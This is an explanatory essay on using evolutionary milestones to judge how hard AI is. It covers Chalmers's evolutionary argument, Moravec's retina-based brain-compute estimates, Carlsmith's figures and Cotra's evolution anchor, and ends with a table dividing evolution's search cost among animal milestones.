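# Using animal-level milestones in evolution to judge how hard AI is

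## The evolutionary argument and the animals it uses

Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to an animal like a mouse, and then only a few million to get from an ape to a human being. Since the 1970s a small number of roboticists and philosophers have thought that this history can inform attempts to build artificial intelligence. Their general claim, the evolutionary argument, is that because blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers can probably produce it too. Some of them also use the earlier animals as milestones. On this view, a machine with the competence of an insect, a reptile, a rodent or a monkey has made a known amount of progress toward human intelligence, and the dates and brain sizes of those animals give some idea of how much remains.

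The last stretch of evolution, from mouse-level animals to humans, was short. If that is because most of the difficulty lay before the mouse, a machine that matched a mouse would already be close to matching a person. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, slides for a talk, the researcher Carl Shulman concluded from this that AI at the level of a mouse or a chimpanzee might give little warning before human-level AI. But if the last stretch was short only because our ancestors were extraordinarily lucky, a mouse-level machine might still be very far from matching a person.

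### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the argument in three lines:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution did that, then we can produce AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers's definitions make the claim more cautious than it looks. "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "Before long" means within centuries, which he chose because other forecasters were talking about decades. A "defeater" is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their capacity to build other intelligent beings, such as a nuclear war or a decision to prevent the research.

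The second line relies on the fact that evolution works without intelligence or forethought. Humans have both, so they should be able to reach the same result much faster. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who made a similar point in 1976 when he wrote that birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before any human managed it.

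One objection to the argument is that evolution had help that engineers will lack. Chalmers lists the candidates: intervention by a superior intelligence, non-mechanical processes, a history too complex to repeat, or an enormous amount of luck. He replies by adding the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. This makes the second premise easier to accept, because whatever happened mechanically and without a miracle seems like something people could do too. But the objections now apply to the first premise, which anyone who suspects extraordinary luck must deny. Chalmers thinks the amended premise is still plausible, but he does not try to measure the luck, and most of the later work on the argument is about measuring it.

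### Two forms of the argument

The three-line argument leaves open how engineers would build AI, so Shulman and Bostrom separate it into two versions. Both share the first two premises, but they can fail for different reasons.

The argument from problem difficulty treats evolution's success as evidence about the problem itself. Its premises run as follows:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
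2. If so, producing it was "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
3. If it was non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

In the "non-hard" case, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. In the hard case, workable designs are rare and no smooth path leads to them. In Shulman and Bostrom's illustration of the hard case, only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life ever develops human-level intelligence.

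They take the first premise as established and are willing to grant the fourth. The third has some intuitive appeal. Shulman points to fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that are hard for evolution but fairly easy for a modern civilisation, because people can plan and use theory, while evolution explores random changes near what already exists. If intelligent search is generally faster, then evolution's record sets an upper bound on how hard a feature is for us to build. But the confidence in engineers has to come from something other than evolution. Shulman and Bostrom add that someone with enough of this confidence would not need the evolutionary argument, because they would expect engineers to solve even problems that evolution cannot.

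The more specific argument from evolutionary algorithms replaces the third premise with the claim that engineers will soon be able to run genetic algorithms (programs that vary a population of candidate designs, keep the better ones and repeat) with as much total optimising power as natural selection applied in our past. Such runs should then produce results comparable to evolution's, including human-level intelligence.

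This version at least depends on a number that one can try to estimate. Shulman and Bostrom tried, and concluded that a straightforward rerun of evolution would stay out of reach even after another century of growth in computing power at the historical rate. It could succeed only if cleverer search eliminated a huge share of the computation, and they could not say how large that share would be, so they fall back on the argument from problem difficulty. Chalmers also listed machine learning, the route that the developers of today's leading models took, as separate from artificial evolution. The computation needed to rerun evolution is therefore mainly of interest as an upper bound on what AI requires.

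Both versions need the second premise, and the obvious evidence for it, that evolution produced us, is suspect. Every civilisation will find that evolution produced its ancestors, whether intelligence evolves on nearly every living planet or on almost none. This bias is called an observation selection effect, and it arises because only worlds with observers can be observed from within. Shulman illustrates it by comparing intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would not expect to find it on our planet, so finding it is good evidence that it is not so hard. But we would find intelligence here however hard it was to evolve, because we are the ones looking. Philosophers disagree about how to correct for the bias, and the two main rival rules, the Self-Sampling Assumption and the Self-Indication Assumption, lead to quite different conclusions about the evolutionary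 argument.

### Dating the milestones

A neuron, or nerve cell, is specialised for carrying and combining signals within the body. The human line of descent is the chain of ancestors that leads to us. Most familiar animals, including chimpanzees, are not on it. Our last common ancestor with chimpanzees is the most recent species from which both they and we descend. Shulman and Bostrom date our last common ancestor with elephants to about 100 million years ago, with crows to about 300 million, and with octopuses to at least 560 million. The ancestor we share with octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature, and octopus intelligence evolved entirely after the split.

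Early mammals and early primates include our ancestors, but insects do not. "Reptile-grade" is a deliberately loose label for the first animals with a roughly reptilian body and brain. It is loose because the lineage that led to mammals split very early from the one that led to today's reptiles and birds, including lizards.

Most discussions start from a chronology like the one in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000), which dates wormlike animals with a few hundred neurons to over 570 million years ago, the first fish to 470 million, amphibians to 370 million and small mammals to 220 million. Newer estimates for the first three differ from his by less than 10%. *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa* (Carlisle, Yin and colleagues, 2024) used a molecular clock, which uses genetic differences between living species to estimate when lineages split, with dated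 fossils to set the rate. It places the first bilaterians, the group that includes worms, insects and vertebrates, at about 578 to 568 million years ago, close to Moravec's date for worms. Its average estimates for vertebrates fall between 504 and 510 million years ago, some 35 to 40 million years before Moravec's fish. *355 million-year-old footprints rewrite the history of backboned land animals* (Uppsala University, 2025) dates the fish that left the sea and gave rise to all land vertebrates to about 390 million years ago, compared with Moravec's 370 million for amphibians.

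The first nervous systems are harder to pin down, since nerve cells rarely fossilise. Sponges have no neurons. Jellyfish and their relatives do, and according to *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* their neurons and those of bilaterians almost certainly have a common origin. The last common ancestor of the two groups must then have had neurons already, and Carlisle and colleagues date that ancestor to roughly 587 to 580 million years ago. (Comb jellies also have nerve cells, but may have evolved them independently.)

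Even this date is now in dispute. In October 2026, Live Science's *Animals may have evolved 200 million years earlier than previously thought* described a new molecular-clock study that puts the first animals at 800 to 700 million years ago, although the oldest known animal fossils are only about 574 million years old. Carlisle and colleagues inferred from the lack of animal fossils in well-preserved older rocks that animals had probably not yet evolved, and the new study rejects that inference. The new study dates the first animals rather than the first neurons, so the nervous-system date might move by less, or not at all.

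The earliest date for reptile-grade animals has also moved back, based on a single rock. The oldest known fossils of the group that contains reptiles, birds and mammals were about 320 million years old until Uppsala University reported clawed footprints on an Australian slab about 355 million years old. Scientific American's *Newly Discovered Fossil Tracks May Rewrite Early History of Reptiles* quoted one scientist, Steven Salisbury, who found the discovery exciting but said its importance depended on whether the tracks had been interpreted correctly.

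The later dates in the table below are round figures from writers on AI, and palaeontologists might adjust them. Some differ between writers. For example, Shulman dates mammals to 280 million years ago, 60 million years earlier than Moravec does.

### Counting the neurons

Nobody can count the neurons of an extinct animal, so living animals have to stand in. *Hydra*, a small freshwater relative of the jellyfish, is a reasonable stand-in for the first nervous systems. It has 500 to 2,000 nerve cells, according to *A new look at the architecture and dynamics of the Hydra nerve net*. For reptiles, Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues (2022) measured 107 species, mostly lizards, snakes and turtles, in *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*. Earlier researchers had covered four. The lizard with the most neurons in their data, the Asian water monitor, has 78 million. Ordinary small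 reptiles have fewer. What We Owe the Future's *Vertebrate neuron counts* (2023) gives an average of about 45 million for them, which it treats as an overestimate.

| Milestone | Date (million years ago) | Neurons per animal |
|---|---|---|
| First nervous systems | 587–580, possibly earlier | 500–2,000 (living *Hydra*) |
| Insects | Roughly 400, from the oldest fossils | 100,000 (fruit fly) to just under 1 million (honeybee) |
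| Early reptile-grade animals | 355 from footprints; 320 from other fossils | Up to about 80 million (living reptiles) |
| Small mammals | 220 (Moravec) | 84 million (golden hamster); up to several hundred million (Moravec) |
| Primates | 85–55 (Shulman) | Up to several billion in early primates (Moravec) |
| Human and chimpanzee split | 6 (Shulman and Bostrom) | About 20 billion (Moravec's figure for early apes) |
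| Modern humans | About 0.3, from the oldest fossils of our species | Just under 100 billion |

The reptile and the small mammal are almost equal in the last column, where a 3.9-kilogram water monitor and a 168-gram hamster have nearly the same number of neurons. But Kverková and colleagues found that mammals have about 20 times as many neurons as reptiles of the same body size. They count only four major jumps of this kind in more than 300 million years: in the first birds, the first mammals, one later group of birds, and the monkeys and apes. They regard neuron number as a better guide to mental capacity than brain weight. Fessl reported in *Reptiles are the Real Bird Brains* that other specialists have doubts about that as well.

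### Time, brain size and search cost

A milestone yields three different quantities, and arguments about AI often slide from one to another.

Elapsed time is the number of years evolution took to get from one milestone to the next. People usually use it to estimate how long engineers will need for the corresponding step. Brain size, measured here by the number of neurons, bears on how powerful a computer must be to run a program as capable as the animal. Moravec instead uses the weight of neural tissue to estimate the computing power of animal brains. Search effort is all the trial and error that went into finding the design, added up over every animal that lived along the way. It bears on how much computing engineers might need to discover such a program.

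The period from the split with chimpanzees to modern humans lasted about 6 million years, or 1 per cent of a timeline of some 580 million years. If early apes had about 20 billion neurons and humans have nearly 100 billion, then roughly four-fifths of the neurons in a human brain were added in that period. As a ratio, however, the increase is only fivefold, far smaller than the jump from *Hydra* to a fruit fly.

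Measuring the size of evolution's search gives yet another answer, because it depends on how many animals there were. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the world holds about 10<sup>19</sup> insects, which at a fruit fly's 10<sup>5</sup> neurons each makes 10<sup>24</sup> insect neurons. Before agriculture there were fewer than 10<sup>7</sup> humans with fewer than 10<sup>11</sup> neurons each, so fewer than 10<sup>18</sup> in all. The world's insects together therefore had at least a million times as many neurons as all humans, even though one human brain has about a million times as many as a fruit fly's. Shulman and Bostrom allow another factor of ten for other animals, such as copepods (tiny crustaceans), birds, reptiles and mammals, which brings the total to 10<sup>25</sup>. If the whole animal kingdom counts as part of evolution's search, almost all of that search took place in animals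 other than humans, and the final steps to humanity added very little.

A computer might be fast enough to run a mouse-like mind even if nobody knows how to program one. Chalmers thought in 2010 that AI's main bottleneck was finding the right algorithms, and that extrapolating hardware growth was a poor way to predict when someone would find them.

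## Converting animal brains into computing power

To compare a computer with a mouse or a monkey, we need to estimate how much computing power matches a given amount of nervous tissue. Moravec based his estimate on the retina, the thin sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye. Biologists understand the retina better than most of the nervous system, and Moravec had spent years writing programs that do similar work for robots. He could therefore estimate how many computer instructions the retina's work would take, and then scale up to whole brains.

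### The retina calculation

Moravec measured computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is a basic step such as adding two numbers. His calculation in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) runs as follows:

1. About a million nerve fibres lead from the retina to the brain. Each carries signals about edges and movement in one small region of the image.
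2. The retina processes about ten images a second, so it makes about 10 million of these detections a second.
3. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement in similar video.
4. Matching the retina therefore takes 10 million × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.

Moravec scaled up his estimate for the retina to the whole brain by weight. He estimated that the layer of the retina that does this processing weighs about 0.02 grams. A human brain weighs about 1,500 grams, or 75,000 times as much, so multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by 75,000 gives 75 million MIPS. He rounded this up to 100 million MIPS, or 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second. The 1998 paper compares volumes instead of weights, but the result is nearly the same because nervous tissue is mostly water.

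These inputs are rough. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith notes that people stop seeing separate images at about ten per second but can still detect flicker at up to about 50. He also cites another estimate of the retina's weight, 0.4 grams, which is 20 times Moravec's. With that weight, the same calculation gives the human brain only about 4 million MIPS.

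Moravec checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary chess program uses about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's chess performance was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, or one-thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a human brain. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply about one-thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, in which case the near-equal match supported the estimate. But nobody had measured that fraction. An estimate ten times higher would fit the match equally well if Kasparov used one three-hundredth of his brainpower.

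Moravec also checked his estimate against the brain's memory capacity. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons) stores about one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte for each MIPS in his estimate. Computers have had roughly the same ratio for most of their history. Moravec pointed out that this is partly because people want machines that respond at human speed, so the agreement may reflect buyers' preferences more than any property of brains.

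### The ladder from insects to humans

Moravec used the same approach to estimate the computing power of other animals' brains. The last column gives what he thought a robot with that much computing power could do.

| Animal | Rating (MIPS) | Expected abilities of a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Insect | 10 to 100 | Follow a guide wire or a few landmarks, and get lost when they change |
| Guppy | 1,000 | Find its way through unfamiliar buildings |
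| Lizard | 5,000 | Do simple chores that its programs cover explicitly |
| Mouse | 100,000 | Learn from rewards and punishments |
| Monkey | 5 million | Rehearse tasks in a simulation before trying them |
| Human | 100 million | Reason abstractly and generalise |

The estimates for the simplest animals are the least certain, and Moravec's own figures for insects are inconsistent. The 1998 paper rates a housefly at 100 MIPS but elsewhere describes 1 MIPS as "barely insect power". A summary of a chapter from his 1998 book, *Power and Presence*, also gives 1 MIPS as the insect level. In 1999 he called 10 MIPS barely insectlike.

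The housefly figure comes from a rate per neuron. In *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998), Moravec divides 100 million MIPS by the human brain's 100 billion neurons to get 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. A housefly has about 100,000 neurons, which gives 100 MIPS. At that rate, 1 MIPS would match an animal with only 1,000 neurons, such as *Hydra*, and a honeybee would be equivalent to nearly 1,000 MIPS, about the same as a guppy.

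The rate also may not apply to insects. Moravec thought 1,000 instructions a second was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire up to 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. His figure is for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. But he also believed that each insect neuron has its own fixed connections and its own job. If so, a program has less repetition to exploit, and matching an insect may take more computing power than its neuron count suggests.

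An error in the retina calculation matters less for the ratios between animals' computing power. If the true figure for the retina were ten times higher, every estimate that Moravec based on it would also be ten times higher, and a human brain would still have 1,000 times the computing power of a mouse brain. The ratios depend on how one scales from the retina to a brain, and Moravec changed his mind about how to do that.

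### Why the human estimate rose a hundredfold

In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls how his estimate for the human brain grew:

- In 1974 he compared the number of switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits, and got about 10<sup>12</sup> operations a second.
- In the mid-1980s he worked out the figure for the retina and scaled it up by the number of neurons, which gave 10<sup>13</sup>.
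- In the 1990s he kept the retina figure but scaled it up by volume, which gave 10<sup>14</sup>.

The last tenfold increase therefore came entirely from the change in scaling. Moravec changed it because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones, so counting neurons seemed to understate how much the rest of the brain does.

He defended the choice by arguing that two small neurons use about as much material and energy as one neuron twice the size, and that evolution can produce either. Evolution should therefore maximize computation per unit of volume, whatever the number of cells. A single neuron with 10,000 synapses might do as much computation as 50 neurons with 50 synapses each.

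This argument makes volume a good guide if evolution optimised all nervous tissue equally well, which is a strong assumption. Carlsmith tried several other ways of scaling up Moravec's retina figure. Scaling by the number of neurons gives 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second for the human brain, and scaling by energy use gives about 4 × 10<sup>12</sup>. Weight and volume give between 4 × 10<sup>12</sup> and 10<sup>14</sup>, depending on the size assumed for the retina. The number of synapses gives 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup>. The choice of scaling can therefore change the answer a thousandfold, and Moravec's final estimate is at the top of the range for his preferred method.

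### Whether the retina is typical

The journal published readers' comments on Moravec's 1998 paper, with his replies, as *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). The computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg doubted that the retina was representative of the rest of the brain, because evolution has highly optimised it for one job, its structure is fairly uniform, and it has to be flat to work. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, seems to be a dense three-dimensional network, which may fit much more computation into the same space.

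Sandberg also preferred to scale by neuron count. He estimated that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and concluded that Moravec's estimate might be 10 to 100 times too small. This looks like a mistake, because a smaller multiplier would mean Moravec's estimate was too large.

Moravec agreed that the retina was untypical, and said he would use another structure if he knew of one with a convincing computer equivalent. But he thought the error could go either way. Vision is so important that the retina may have evolved to do more computation for its size than average brain tissue, in which case 100 million MIPS is too high. But the retina also has to be thin and transparent. The rest of the brain doesn't have those constraints and may have evolved better designs, in which case the figure is too low.

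Moravec's method has the clear advantage that it doesn't depend on how neurons work internally. Another reader, Paul Hughes, suggested that tiny protein tubes inside neurons might take part in computation, which would raise the estimate at least a hundredfold. Moravec replied that he had started from what the retina as a whole achieves, which is edge and motion detection, and that a computer can do this with 1,000 MIPS. He allowed for an exception if the retina turned out to do something that nobody yet suspected.

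The retina does more than Moravec counted. Carlsmith notes that it also anticipates the path of moving objects, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, adjusts to different levels of light, and suppresses vision while the eye jumps from one point to another. Researchers have trained neural networks to predict the signals of individual output cells in the retina. Carlsmith estimates that these networks need 10 million to 100 million operations a second for each cell, compared with Moravec's 1,000. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, up to a million times Moravec's figure.

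Carlsmith treats these results as weak evidence, partly because the networks have to predict each cell's pulses, which may take much more computation than doing the retina's job. The networks' size also reflects the researchers' design choices, and nobody has shown that smaller ones would fail. Image-recognition networks are the most telling comparison. They can name the objects in larger, full-colour pictures using about 10<sup>10</sup> operations a second, which is only ten times Moravec's figure for the retina, even though the task includes much that the retina does not do.

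### Weight and neuron count

Scaling by weight assumes that a gram of mouse brain does as much computing as a gram of monkey brain, but the number of neurons per gram varies widely between species. In 2006 Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues counted the brain cells of six rodent species. The largest, the capybara, has 23 times as many neurons as a mouse, according to the Harvard database BioNumbers, but its brain is about 180 times as heavy.

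Primates keep their neurons more tightly packed as their brains grow, and some birds pack them even more tightly. According to *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016), parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same weight. *Bird Brains Have Numerous Neurons* (Lewis, 2016) reports that they have four times as many as rodents with brains of the same weight.

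The table below rates five animals by brain weight, at about 67,000 MIPS per gram, and by neuron count, at Moravec's 1,000 instructions a second per neuron. The two ratings agree for humans because Moravec derived the per-neuron rate from the human brain.

| Animal | Brain weight | Neurons | MIPS by weight | MIPS by neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldcrest (a tiny songbird) | 0.36 g | 164 million | 24,000 | 164,000 |
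| Mouse | 0.42 g | 71 million | 28,000 | 71,000 |
| Capybara | 76 g | 1.6 billion | 5 million | 1.6 million |
| Rhesus monkey | 87 g | 6.4 billion | 6 million | 6.4 million |
| Human | 1,500 g | 100 billion | 100 million | 100 million |

The capybara matches the 5 million MIPS that Moravec gave a monkey when computing power is estimated from brain weight, but it gets only a quarter of the rhesus monkey's rating when the estimate is based on neuron count. The goldcrest rates just below the mouse by brain weight and more than twice as high by neuron count.

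Neither method gives the mouse the 100,000 MIPS that Moravec assigned it. He assumed a human brain was about 1,000 times the size of a mouse's, but the ratio is closer to 3,600. The lizard's figure is harder to estimate. The Asian water monitor has 78 million neurons, which would give it 78,000 MIPS, slightly more than the mouse and about 16 times Moravec's figure for a lizard. Most lizards, however, are much smaller and have far fewer neurons.

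Counting neurons also has problems. The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement, has about 80 per cent of a human's neurons but only about 10 per cent of the brain's weight. Many of its neurons are small cells with few synapses. If every neuron counted equally, the cerebellum would do about four-fifths of the brain's computing. Yet Carlsmith cites reports of people born without a cerebellum whose intelligence was only mildly affected, although others had severe impairments.

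Kverková and colleagues found that mammals have about 69 times as many neurons in the cerebellum as reptiles of the same body size, but only about nine times as many in the telencephalon, the front part of the brain that researchers usually associate with higher cognition. If cerebellar neurons do less computing than others, the twentyfold difference in total neurons overstates mammals' advantage in computing power.

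### Later estimates for the human brain

Carlsmith's preferred method adds up the activity of the brain's parts and does not use the retina. He measures computation in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on a computer) and its rate in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The brain has roughly 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, and each receives a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second on average. That makes 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> signals a second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for the effects of each signal gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s.

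Within this range, Carlsmith thinks 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software. He thinks there is less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> is needed. Moravec's 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second is inside Carlsmith's range, at a tenth of his central figure. An instruction is not quite the same as a FLOP, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

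The main reason for a higher estimate is that single neurons may be more complicated than Carlsmith's method allows for. One group needed a seven-layer neural network to imitate a detailed model of a single neuron from the cortex. Running such a network for every neuron in the brain would take about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s.

But counting the activity of parts can also produce a huge overestimate. Carlsmith gives the example of the V100, a graphics chip with about 20 billion transistors that runs at about a billion cycles a second. Someone who did not understand the chip might count one FLOP per transistor per cycle and estimate 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s. The chip performs about 10<sup>14</sup>, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Moravec made a similar objection in 1998, when Sandberg counted signals between groups of neurons in the cortex and got 10<sup>16</sup> operations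 a second. Moravec replied that the number of switching events is a poor guide to the final result of the computation, which is what matters.

More recent work has not narrowed the range:

- *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives 8.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> to 1.7 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. These figures are high largely because they use the fastest rate at which neurons can fire, 1,000 to 2,000 times a second, where Carlsmith uses an average of once a second or less.
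- *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10<sup>15</sup>.
- *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10<sup>16</sup>, and notes that the literature has no standard answer.

A single number for processing speed also leaves out memory and the speed of connections between chips. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, found that these are now the main hardware limits on simulations of mammal brains. Those simulations copy the brain's internal workings, which Moravec did not aim to do, but Carlsmith says that memory and communication can limit AI programs too.

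Errors of this size have a limited effect on forecasts as long as computers keep improving exponentially. If computing power doubles every year, as Moravec thought it was doing in the 1990s, a tenfold error shifts a date by a little over three years. Carlsmith's whole range, a factor of 10,000, corresponds to about 13 years. Slower growth makes these shifts proportionally longer.

### Whether hardware sets the pace

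Converting animal brains into computing power helps forecast AI only if computing power is what holds AI back. Moravec thought it was. He argued that computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful from 1960 to 1990, but AI researchers had less and less money to spend on each machine, so they stayed at about 1 MIPS and made poor progress. After 1990, the power available to them doubled every year, and programs soon began to read text, recognise speech and steer cars across the country.

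The economist Robin Hanson questioned this in the published commentary. He pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided the fields Moravec used as examples, such as chess, image analysis and speech recognition, because they seemed to need so much computing power. Those researchers had chosen problems where they thought the obstacle was a program's lack of knowledge. Progress in Moravec's fields could therefore follow hardware closely even if progress on those other problems did not.

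Moravec answered that the researchers had made "a giant mistake" in trying to copy only the conscious surface of human thought. He said most intelligence is unconscious and needs both enormous computing power and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson then asked whether faster hardware would speed up acquiring that knowledge. Moravec did not answer directly. He conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if researchers suddenly got vastly more computing power, but maintained that under current conditions hardware determined the pace of progress.

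Hanson also objected that if progress depends on the power of each researcher's computer, a government could speed up AI by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. Moravec responded with a small model. In it, a researcher and a basic computer each cost $100,000 a year, human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. With 1,000 researchers who start at 100 MIPS each, the hardware is ready in year 20. Firing half of them and doubling the computing power of the rest brings this forward to year 19. With only ten researchers, each with a supercomputer, the hardware is ready in year 14.

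But Moravec did not think ten people could do enough trial and error in 14 years to find the right programs. He conceded much of Hanson's point by treating the researchers' work as a requirement that hardware cannot replace. Hanson replied that the model needed to specify how many trials success would take and how that number depends on researchers and computers. He added that if extra workers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop research immediately and hire millions of people once the hardware became cheap enough.

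Another commentator, Włodzisław Duch, pointed out that Japan's Fifth Generation project had promised machines that could make enormous numbers of logical inferences per second, but little came of it. Duch thought that speed and the right structure were both necessary. Moravec responded by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain was only 1,000 times smaller than a human's, he said, while the computers used for AI had been 100 million times too weak. This is a good argument that the early researchers could not have succeeded with the machines they had, though it does not show that they would have succeeded with better ones.

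Later hardware supports Hanson and Duch on this point. By 2020, a V100 chip costing about $10,000 could perform 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, Moravec's figure for a human brain, but nobody had a program that gave it human abilities.

Machine learning has since blurred the line between hardware and software, because developers now use computing power to produce the software. Moravec partly foresaw this, expecting manufacturers to train programs on machines perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer and then copy the results into each robot. Training can take far more computation than running the finished program. In Carlsmith's example, the image-recognition network ResNet-152 needs about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP to classify one picture, but its developers used about 10<sup>19</sup> to train it, a billion times as many. Moravec's ratings cover only the computing power needed to run a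 mind like an animal's and leave out the computation needed to develop one.

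## What evolution's search cost at each milestone

Shulman and Bostrom estimated how fast a computer would have to be to repeat evolution's search. They counted only what happens in nervous systems. Engineers can run their machines on electricity, so they don't need to rediscover the chemistry that powers living cells, although much of evolution's search may have gone into that chemistry. This excludes most organisms, since there are more than 10<sup>30</sup> bacteria and similar single-celled organisms but only about 10<sup>19</sup> insects.

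### How fast a computer would have to be

A program that evolves artificial brains has to test each candidate, and the tests usually take most of the computing. Testing a brain plausibly means simulating how the animal develops, learns and behaves. Shulman and Bostrom therefore count neurons instead of animals:

1. About 10<sup>25</sup> neurons are alive at any one time.
2. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s to run.
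3. Nervous systems have existed for less than a billion years. To fit a billion years into one year, the simulation must run a billion times faster than life.
4. The computer therefore needs 10<sup>25</sup> × 10<sup>3</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> = 10<sup>37</sup> FLOP/s.

The computation required depends heavily on how much detail the simulation includes. The last column below gives the total computation, which is each speed multiplied by the 3 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds in a year.

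| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed for a one-year rerun (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated as units | 1 to 10 | 10<sup>34</sup> to 10<sup>35</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>42</sup> |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10<sup>37</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>44</sup> |
| Realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10<sup>40</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>47</sup> |
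| Each neuron divided into many parts | 10<sup>9</sup> to 10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>43</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>50</sup> to 4 × 10<sup>51</sup> |

The published range is 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> FLOP/s. The upper end fits these inputs, but the lower end seems to be an error, since the neuron model that needs the least compute gives 10<sup>34</sup>.

When Shulman and Bostrom wrote, the fastest supercomputer ran at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. A century of growth at that rate would multiply the supercomputer's speed by 10<sup>15</sup>, to 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP/s. That barely reaches the bottom of their published range and is a thousand times too slow for the corrected one.

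### Cotra's evolution anchor

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate in a long draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. She wanted to know how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" model, meaning one with at least as much effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Her evolution anchor assumes that engineers' methods are about as efficient as natural selection. On that assumption, training the model takes as much computation as all animal brains have performed since the first neurons:

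10<sup>16</sup> seconds × 10<sup>21</sup> animals × 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP/s per animal = 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP

The first number is a rough figure for 600 million years. The other two are for a world populated by nematodes, which are tiny worms. Cotra chose nematodes because small animals are so numerous that they probably did most of the computing. Today's 7 billion humans, at Carlsmith's 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s each, together perform 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP/s, nearly as much as all the nematodes. But for most of human existence there were fewer than 10 million people, who together performed about a thousandth as much as the nematodes.

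Cotra's estimate is an amount of computation, so it doesn't depend on whether the rerun takes a year or a century. It is about 3,000 times smaller than the total that Shulman and Bostrom's inputs give for very simple neurons. A nematode has about 300 neurons, so Cotra's estimate assumes roughly 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> neurons running at about 30 FLOP/s each. Shulman and Bostrom assume about 30 times as many neurons, 30 times as many FLOP/s per neuron, and three times as many seconds of evolution.

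The evolution anchor was one of six in Cotra's report, and she gave it a weight of only 10 per cent, according to a summary by the research institute Epoch AI. Her lifetime anchor, which covers one human brain from birth to age 32, came to about 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. Three anchors based on the behaviour of artificial neural networks together had the most weight, and their central values ranged from 10<sup>32</sup> to 10<sup>37</sup> FLOP. Cotra told the podcast AXRP (2021) that her model's answer spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

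### Dividing the cost among the milestones

If the world's stock of neurons has stayed roughly constant for 600 million years, the share of evolution's search completed by any date equals the share of that time that had passed. The first insects appeared 200 million years in, so the search would have been a third complete.

The table applies this rule to Cotra's total. Its last column counts only the neurons of our own ancestors and their populations, using the assumptions below.

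| Milestone | Million years ago | Share of search, all animals | Computation so far (FLOP) | Share of search, human line only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First insects | 400 | 33% | 3.3 × 10<sup>40</sup> | Not on the line |
| Early reptile-grade animals | 355 | 41% | 4.1 × 10<sup>40</sup> | 0.5% |
| Small mammals | 220 | 63% | 6.3 × 10<sup>40</sup> | 2% |
| Early primates | 60 | 90% | 9.0 × 10<sup>40</sup> | 5% |
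| Human and chimpanzee split | 6 | 99% | 9.9 × 10<sup>40</sup> | 38% |
| Modern humans | About 0 | 100% | 10<sup>41</sup> | 100% |

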